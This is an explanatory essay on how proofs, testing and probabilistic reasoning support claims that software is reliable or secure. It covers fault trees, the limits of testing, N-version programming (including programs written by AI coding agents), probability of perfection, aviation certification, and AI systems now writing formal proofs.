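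On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American *post-quantum* standards. Those standards specify algorithms that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Three days earlier, Matishak and Martin (2026) had reported in *Feds* that, according to US agencies, the discoveries affect some systems now in use.

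The companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so any proof that assumed otherwise had a false premise from the start. Its logic is unchanged, but the proof is no longer a reason to trust the protocol.

Newer cryptography isn't necessarily safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

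The practical defence is to make algorithms easy to replace, which Otto (2026) describes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* as the real measure of readiness. Proofs can also be designed to allow replacement. If a protocol's proof assumes only that nobody can forge a signature, engineers can replace a broken signature scheme with a sound one and keep the proof. But replacing an encryption algorithm doesn't protect messages that an opponent has already recorded.

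### Do the assumptions cost too much?

Murray and van Oorschot argue that proofs also affect the systems themselves, because developers change the code or restrict how people may use it to make the proof go through. Some of these changes may not stop any real attack. Murray helped prove confidentiality for seL4, and that proof requires the owner to turn off device interrupts, the signals that tell a program when a device needs attention. Drivers have to repeatedly check the device instead.

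The theorem does not cover systems that use interrupts, so it gives no assurance to owners who need them, even those who only want to keep programs out of one another's memory. The proof probably contains a weaker theorem that would suit these owners. Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance for this reason. They expect a large proof to keep some value when one of its assumptions fails, but nobody knows how to measure that value.

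A proof can even be about a system that nobody uses. Dowling and Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and added an extra message to it so that they could use standard proof techniques. The proof would apply only to users who adopted the extra message, which would make their connection slower. Murray and van Oorschot found it unclear whether the message stops a real attack or only makes the proof easier.

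Defenders of verification reply that an explicit list of assumptions tells reviewers where to look. Klein wrote in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", leaving people to examine what remains. Other methods have assumptions too. Testers who run a program on millions of random inputs assume that it will never reach a state in use that it didn't reach in testing, an assumption Murray and van Oorschot think is almost certainly false for any non-trivial program.

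The failures in this section mostly support the defenders of formal verification, because many of them were close to the proved code or involved a stated assumption. In KRACK, the clearest case, the rule against repeating packet numbers was a stated condition of the encryption proof, and anyone who compared it with the handshake could have found the attack. But Murray and van Oorschot note that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to make that comparison.

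The defenders' reply is weaker when an assumption is hidden in the model. The Arm model that the seL4 team searched has about 7,000 lines of definitions, and a reader would have to notice what is missing from them. Even the theorems take work to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

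## How does safety engineering use probability, and where does testing run out?

Safety engineers start by assuming that parts will fail. They estimate how often a valve sticks, for example, and design a plant so that the worst outcomes are the least likely. They define *risk* as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood. An accident that costs $50 million and happens on average once in 10,000 years carries a risk of $5,000 a year.

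A Gresham College lecture points out that how much risk to accept is a social question rather than an engineering one. Once someone has set the acceptable risk for the whole plant, engineers can calculate how reliable each part has to be.

### A small fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

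Suppose the cooling pump on a chemical tank breaks down once in ten years on average. A shutdown system must then cut off the heat. It has two temperature sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, and one valve. Each sensor has a *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) of 0.01, meaning that it fails on average once in every 100 times it is needed. The valve's pfd is 0.001.

- Both sensors fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
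- The shutdown fails because both sensors fail or the valve sticks: 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.
- The tank overheats because the pump breaks down and the shutdown fails: 0.1 × 0.0011 = 0.00011 per year, or about once in 9,000 years.

If overheating costs $50 million, the risk is $5,500 a year. A third sensor would hardly reduce it, but a second valve that fails independently of the first would reduce it to about $500, so the owner should buy the valve if it costs less than $5,000 a year.

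Multiplying the sensors' probabilities assumes that one sensor's failure does not make the other's more likely. If both draw power from a supply that fails on one demand in 1,000, the original shutdown system's pfd nearly doubles, to 0.0021.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules define a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". Each such failure must be so unlikely that it is not expected to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby derives a numerical limit from this requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, and each subsystem could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each must therefore happen less than once in 10⁷ × 100 hours, which is a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A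 single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach 10⁹ hours.

This is a rough target. If all 100 failures occurred at exactly this rate, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a single system that just met the target would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't find that unreasonable, given how many such systems an aircraft has. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour.

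### How software can have a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, so its failure rate is the chance of meeting an input that triggers a fault, such as an array large enough to make a binary search overflow. Engineers call these failures "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of hardware, which suggests that probability doesn't apply to software. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this misleading, because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive.

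In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put this into a formula. If each input has a probability *p* of causing a failure, and the program handles *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

which is close to *Kpt* when *Kpt* is small. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to 10⁻⁹, *p* has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

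Faults differ widely in how often they appear. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### What testing can establish

Testing works well for modest targets. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to 1 percent at about 4,600 tests. An engineer who sees 4,600 realistic demands without a failure can therefore be 99 percent confident that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. To show 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence, the engineer needs about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at about 10⁻⁴.

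The aviation target is far beyond that limit. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculate the mean time to failure as

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

If testers run *n* copies and replace any that fail, they can expect to wait μ × r/n hours to see *r* failures. The table shows the wait for one failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
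|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of these systems would rarely allow more than ten copies to be tested at once. That argument is weaker now, since a million simulated copies would need only a little over a year. But the simulator would have to produce the same inputs as real flights, in the same proportions, including situations that arise once in a billion hours, and nobody has flight records long enough to check that it does.

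Test conditions have to match the conditions of use very closely. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals and had even tried to prevent this. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing without a jammer would have missed the dependence, however many tests were run.

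Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can check the same target in about 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than running them in real time.

Testers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Common bugs turn up early, while rare ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood adds that any fix may introduce a new fault. For a safety-critical program,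 he recommends counting only the failure-free running since the last fix as evidence of reliability.

### An even chance of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini asked what testers can conclude from the best possible result, a long run with no failures at all. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a tester initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another *t* hours is

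t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99 percent chance of surviving another ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the tester has to observe a billion hours without a failure.

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it and how. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a strong initial belief would change the answer, but they ask what could justify it. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* projects, similar reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 percent, which is far too low. In another example, a tester wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing,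 but can test it for only a thousand. The tester would need to be almost that confident in the program before testing began.

Littlewood distinguishes the reliability that engineers achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate in advance, so the limits of testing do not show that critical software is unreliable. He notes that recent airliners' safety records have borne out their makers' claims, although equally competent engineers got the Ariane 5 rocket wrong.

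Standards for critical software mostly prescribe how the software is developed, not a measured failure rate. DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, listed 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The corresponding failure rates are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby asks how one more objective, a stricter form of test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable, which the guidelines do not explain.

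### Do three programs fail independently?

Hardware engineers arrive at very small failure probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures, as with the two temperature sensors. *N-version programming* applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write programs from one specification, the computer runs all of them, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

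Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

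The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes in the geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, because each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both universities.

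Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. Multiplying their failure rates would give a joint failure on one input in a million. But if the versions fail independently on the hard inputs, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high.

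Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. Other researchers' experiments later confirmed the result.

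Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same error. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

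Voting still helped, since the average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but engineers can't calculate its benefit by multiplying the individual programs' failure rates.

Testers can't measure the benefit of using multiple software versions at the reliability aviation requires either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

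### When an attacker chooses the input

All these calculations assume that inputs arrive in the proportions of normal use, but an attacker picks the input that causes a failure. Ladkin gives the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of input values puts it into maintenance mode. That combination might hardly ever occur by chance, but a malicious insider could use it to keep the software out of action almost continuously.

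*The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an abstract in which Cormac Herley argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Roger Schell made the same objection to tiger teams. By contrast, a year without accidents is at least weak evidence that the next year will be similar.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort instead of by time. Effort would include money, hours, skill and the size of a bribe. An owner could then state, for example, that an attacker who spends $100,000 has a 5 percent chance of getting in. The effort is easy to calculate for password guessing. With a million equally likely passwords, an attacker who never repeats a guess will need about 500,000 guesses on average.

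Littlewood and colleagues recognised that most attacks are much harder to model:

- Attackers learn from failure. Someone who has ruled out 900,000 of the million passwords is much closer to getting in, and could sell the list to another attacker. But attackers also try their most promising ideas first, so their chances may fall as they go on. Littlewood and colleagues did not know which effect was stronger.
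- Attackers invent methods that the owner never imagined, so there is no fixed set of inputs from which to draw a sample.
- After one successful attack, repeating it may take almost no effort.
- Owners and attackers know different things about the system, so they will reasonably give different probabilities for the same break-in. The owner may not even notice some break-ins.

Cryptographers estimate the effort needed to find a key, but only for the methods they know. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that these estimates can become outdated without warning.

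Researchers have tried to collect real data on security. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, describe two experiments to measure attackers' effort and rewards. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, mapped a large real system's vulnerabilities as a graph of privileges and calculated how difficult they would be to exploit. But *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), which surveyed work from 1981 to 2008, found it "strikingly unclear" whether most methods for measuring security were valid. A system's owner therefore has much less evidence for estimating the chance of a break-in than an engineer has for estimating a valve's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

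### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight and is now at MIT, has a more basic objection to these methods. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she argues that fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. A system that depends heavily on software can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended.

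Suppose the chemical tank's shutdown software ignores the temperature for the first ten minutes after a start, because the designers assumed that the tank would always start cold. If an operator restarts the tank while it is still hot, the cooling cannot keep up and the tank overheats, even though the pump, sensors and valve all work and the software meets its specification. Better parts would not prevent this accident or change its calculated risk, because no part failed and the fault tree has no branch for it.

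Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), it identifies more causes of accidents than traditional techniques do, including many that involve no failure or unreliability. STPA does not need a probability for each cause, so analysts don't have to invent numbers, but without probabilities it is harder to decide how much a second valve is worth.

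Her objection also applies to proof. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

This objection applies less to realistic testing of the whole plant than to a fault tree. If testers count every dangerous outcome, they will include a hot restart that overheats the tank, even though nobody had thought of it. But they will see this failure only if operators restart hot tanks often enough for a hot restart to occur during the test.

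## Can a proof support a probability of failure?

A fault tree needs a failure probability for every part, including the software, and a proof does not supply one. In 2000 Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University in London, suggested connecting proofs to failure probabilities by having an assessor estimate a program's *probability of imperfection*, or pnp, rather than how often it fails. The pnp is the probability that the program contains any fault that could ever make it fail in use.

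Rushby shows how to get from pnp to a probability of failure. On a randomly chosen demand,

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × pnp

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. The chance that an imperfect program fails can't be more than 1, so

P(fails) = P(fails if imperfect) × pnp ≤ pnp

An assessor who knows nothing about how an imperfect program would behave can still use the right-hand side. Doing so amounts to assuming that such a program fails every time.

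A particular program either has a fault or doesn't, but its probability of not being perfect (pnp) can be defined by considering other programs that might have been written in its place. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, imagine all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same problem by the same methods. If one in a hundred of those would contain a fault, pnp is 0.01. Like a coin's tendency to land heads, pnp is a property of the world that the assessor has to estimate. More evidence reduces the assessor's uncertainty about pnp but doesn't change pnp itself.

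### Never failing, and failing on the next demand

An assessor who settles on a pnp of 0.01 for a verified shutdown program can be 99 percent confident that it will never fail, however long it runs. Before Littlewood's proposal, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) compared this kind of claim with a failure rate in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. The failure rate needed for the same confidence falls as the program's working life gets longer. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, calculate that 99 percent confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and that surviving 10,000 demands requires about 10⁻⁶.

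But a pnp of 0.01 is a very weak claim about the next demand. The bound gives a pfd of at most 0.01, which is ten million times the 10⁻⁹ that the most critical systems need. Both statements are true because the bound allows for a case in which 99 out of 100 programs never fail and the other one always does.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that 90 percent confidence that software has no faults would alone satisfy the wording of aviation's rule on catastrophic failures. But they doubt that anyone would accept the software if, when it did have faults, it might fail on one flight in a hundred. So the assessor also needs evidence that the software would seldom fail even if it had faults, and that evidence can come from running it.

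Failure-free running supports a much stronger prediction if the assessor already thinks the program may be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini found that a program that has run without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without one. Strigini and Povyakalo assume an even chance that the program is perfect and, if it isn't, the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. Their formula then puts the chance of running as long again without failure at 82 percent or more. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident of perfection, that minimum rises to about 97 percent. A single failure invalidates the claim, which they consider realistic because engineers would normally withdraw a product that failed and look for the fault.

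In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though the type may go on to make 100 million. The regulator needs to be confident only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. This seems a fair account, though it means that part of the evidence comes from early flights that carry passengers.

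Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a starting belief that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another. An assessor therefore has to work out the worst case separately for each claim.

### A simple channel behind a complex one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was perfect, so the system's target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

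Littlewood and Rushby analysed pairs like this, with a complex channel A and a simple channel B. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

P(both fail) ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B)

If pfd(A) is 10⁻³ and pnp(B) is 10⁻², the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Suppose 100 power stations each have a separately developed channel B. On average, 99 of them have a perfect B, and their protection never fails. In the worst case, the remaining station's B fails whenever A does, so its protection fails once in 1,000 demands. Averaged over all 100 stations, that is one failure in 100,000 demands.

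Engineers can't multiply the pfds of two fallible programs in this way, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. But whether B has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so if the assessor already knows pnp(B), learning that A has just failed doesn't change it. A's failure may well change the chance that an imperfect B fails on the same demand, but the bound already assumes that an imperfect B will fail whenever A does.

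A backup can also act when it shouldn't. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled so fast that a monitoring system classified the readings as faulty. It reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank while they tried to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had set a limit that a real stall could exceed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the value of even a perfect monitor is limited by the properties it monitors.

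### When one mistake affects both channels

The product of pfd(A) and pnp(B) is a bound if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misread a requirement, the assessor should also be more concerned that B is imperfect.

In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps could no longer send them commands. A separate device measured the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was working properly, and this mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning.

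Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd(A) × pnp(B)

They set C to 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. The earlier example then gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, repeats the calculation with a pnp of 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing B's pnp tenfold therefore removes less than half of the risk, and no proof about B can bring the total below C.

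Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, found a method that works however the assessor's beliefs about A and B are linked. They sum it up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that pfd(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that pnp(B) is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This leaves 15 percent doubt, within which the system's pfd could have almost any value.

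Testing B cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion demands, because both will pass every test. If the assessor begins with only a few rough beliefs, even an endless run of successes may not raise the worst-case confidence in perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore require only that a program be *quasi-perfect*, meaning that its pfd is below a threshold ε small enough that it will probably never fail in service. For a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99 percent chance of no failures.

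If p is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound for the pair becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p) + pfd(A) × p

With ε at 10⁻⁷ and the other numbers as before, this comes to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, so the relaxation barely changes the result. Testing can now raise the assessor's confidence, but slowly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, the upper limit on p starts at 10 percent, is still 2.5 percent after 100,000 demands without a failure, and becomes negligible only after ten million.

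### Where the number comes from

Rushby suggests how an assessor might estimate the pnp of verified software. He would allow 10⁻⁴ for the chance that someone formalized the requirements or assumptions incorrectly, 10⁻⁴ for gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ for the chance that the proof tool accepted something false. These add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. He ranks the three from personal experience, and thinks an assessor could justify such figures after challenging the specification thoroughly and testing the program.

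The obvious objection is that these numbers are judgements. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assessing pnp, which is why they chose 10⁻² for their example. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and may never find out whether any was perfect.

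A track record would be better evidence, but it would have to be very long. The calculation that gives 4,600 successful demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ also applies to whole programs. For 99 percent confidence in a pnp of 0.01, a developer would need about 460 earlier programs, all perfect. A pnp of 10⁻⁴ would require about 46,000.

Zhao and colleagues make more progress by making a weaker claim and assuming some initial beliefs. In one example, the assessor starts with a 5 percent doubt that a development process has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) below 0.1. Ten similar products with long failure-free records reduce the doubt to 2 percent, and fifty reduce it to 0.05 percent. The researchers acknowledge that few companies will have fifty such products.

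The most closely examined verified systems do not support a figure like 10⁻⁴. IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, CompCert and seL4 all turned out to have faults, mostly in parts the proofs didn't cover. These systems are much larger than a simple safety monitor, so we can't infer the pnp of a program with a few hundred lines from their record. But until there is data on small verified programs, 10⁻² is easier to defend than 10⁻⁴.

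The best argument for using explicit numbers is that certifiers already make such judgements without writing them down. Zhao and colleagues imagine a regulator and a power company negotiating over each number in the calculation instead of over the company's assurance that its software is perfect. The two sides would then at least know what they had to argue about. In the paper's example, a tenfold change in one number raises the regulator's final doubt from 0.12 percent to 11 percent.

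### If an attacker finds every flaw

All these results assume that demands arise by chance. If an attacker instead searches for flaws and finds any that exist, an imperfect program is almost certain to fail, so P(fails) is nearly equal to pnp. Years of failure-free service no longer help much, because they show only that an imperfect program would seldom fail in ordinary use.

The bound for the two-channel system weakens even more. An attacker who knows of a demand that A can't handle will present it, so A's chance of failure rises from 10⁻³ to 1. The bound then rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², which is pnp(B).

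This argument is not an established result, and its premise is too strong for many systems. The flaw behind the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi went unnoticed for more than a decade, so an imperfect program may well survive for years. But its owner has no reliable way to estimate how long, and AI is making flaws easier to find, so it seems prudent to assume that attackers will find the flaw. Assuming that an imperfect program always fails is much less pessimistic for security than for accidents.

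Choosing pnp is also harder than the argument suggests. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand occurs, whereas a claim of perfection carries over to any use with the same range of demands. The claim therefore still holds if an attacker only sends rare inputs more often. But attackers also widen the range, for example by accessing memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring cells change. A pnp estimated for normal use would then be too low. However, many faults are useless to an attacker, and an assessor concerned only with stolen data can leave them out.

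Even a sound estimate of 0.01 for the probability of non-perfection (pnp) has different consequences when the software is under attack. If a million devices run the same program, there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker could use one flaw to compromise all of them. An accidental fault would more likely show up in a few devices at a time, giving the owner a chance to repair the rest.

### Assurance cases and aircraft software

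Engineers usually combine proof and probability in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes how each step of the argument derives a claim from smaller claims. Confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in those claims and in the step itself.

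For the chemical tank, the main claim might be that it overheats less than once in 9,000 years. Maintenance records would support the pump's failure rate, and tests would support the figures for the sensors and valve. A proof would support the claim that the shutdown program meets its specification. The case would also need a claim that the specification is right, and a reviewer who thought of a restart with a hot tank could challenge that claim.

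Robin Bloomfield and Rushby call such a challenge a *defeater*. In their method, Assurance 2.0, developers search for defeaters and answer them. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Some engineers just count defeaters, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score such as "seven out of nine", meaning that the developers have resolved seven of the nine they identified. That score does not imply a 78 percent chance of safety, because the two unresolved defeaters may be the most serious.

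*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable probability for a whole safety case. It still applies Assurance 2.0's probabilities because they may help compare cases.

Aviation attaches failure rates to levels of checking. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, set out the figures for DO-178C, the current guidelines for aircraft software:

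| Level | Objectives | Associated failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 10⁻³ |
| C | 62 | 10⁻⁵ |
| B | 69 | 10⁻⁷ |
| A | 71 | 10⁻⁹ |

Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra objectives at each level make the certifier more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. This would answer Rushby's earlier question about how the extra objectives affect reliability. To test this theory, they proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of seven objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address.

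DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification in place of some reviews and tests. They must show that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and justify its assumptions. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about code does not show that the code and the hardware work together. Rushby had similarly recommended testing verified software because tests can expose a false assumption in the proof.

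Another set of aviation guidelines, ARP 4754, allows designers to build a Level A system from a Level C main channel and a simpler Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby offer their bound as a mathematical basis for this rule. If the main channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the monitor needs a pnp of 10⁻⁴ to bring the system's failure rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation excludes failures in any sensors the two share. Rushby considers such a pnp feasible for a small verified program, but no developer has the track record to confirm it.

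## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

To support a claim that a program has a low probability of imperfection, a developer needs a record of hundreds of verified programs, and for decades hardly anyone could afford to verify even one. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. Each line of C in seL4 took half a person-day of proof work. Users also bear most of the cost of a program's bugs, so its developers have little reason to pay for proof.

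Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Within a year, AI systems were writing proofs about widely used software in weeks.

### Why proof suits language models

Language models produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong. In most kinds of writing a person has to catch the mistakes, but in a proof assistant the checker does. If a model's midpoint proof includes the step low + high ≤ 2·low, the checker rejects it, and the model can use the error message to try something else. A model that gets a difficult step right only one time in ten has a 99 percent chance of getting past it within 44 independent attempts, and the failures use only computing time.

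This works only if the checker (in Lean, the kernel) is sound, as Leonardo de Moura noted in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*.

AI also increases the demand for proof, because it writes code faster than people can review it. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have a person review it, and said he would then prefer the AI's code to handwritten code. He expected specifications to become the hard part, but still counted this as progress because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand.

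At first, AI systems needed a lot of help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert as its "project manager". By November 2026, Keles thought it hard to dispute that verification had gone mainstream (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). He pointed to the number of new verification companies and to several large projects, but had serious doubts about what some of the proofs were worth.

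### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

One of those projects came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, free collections of code that other programs reuse.

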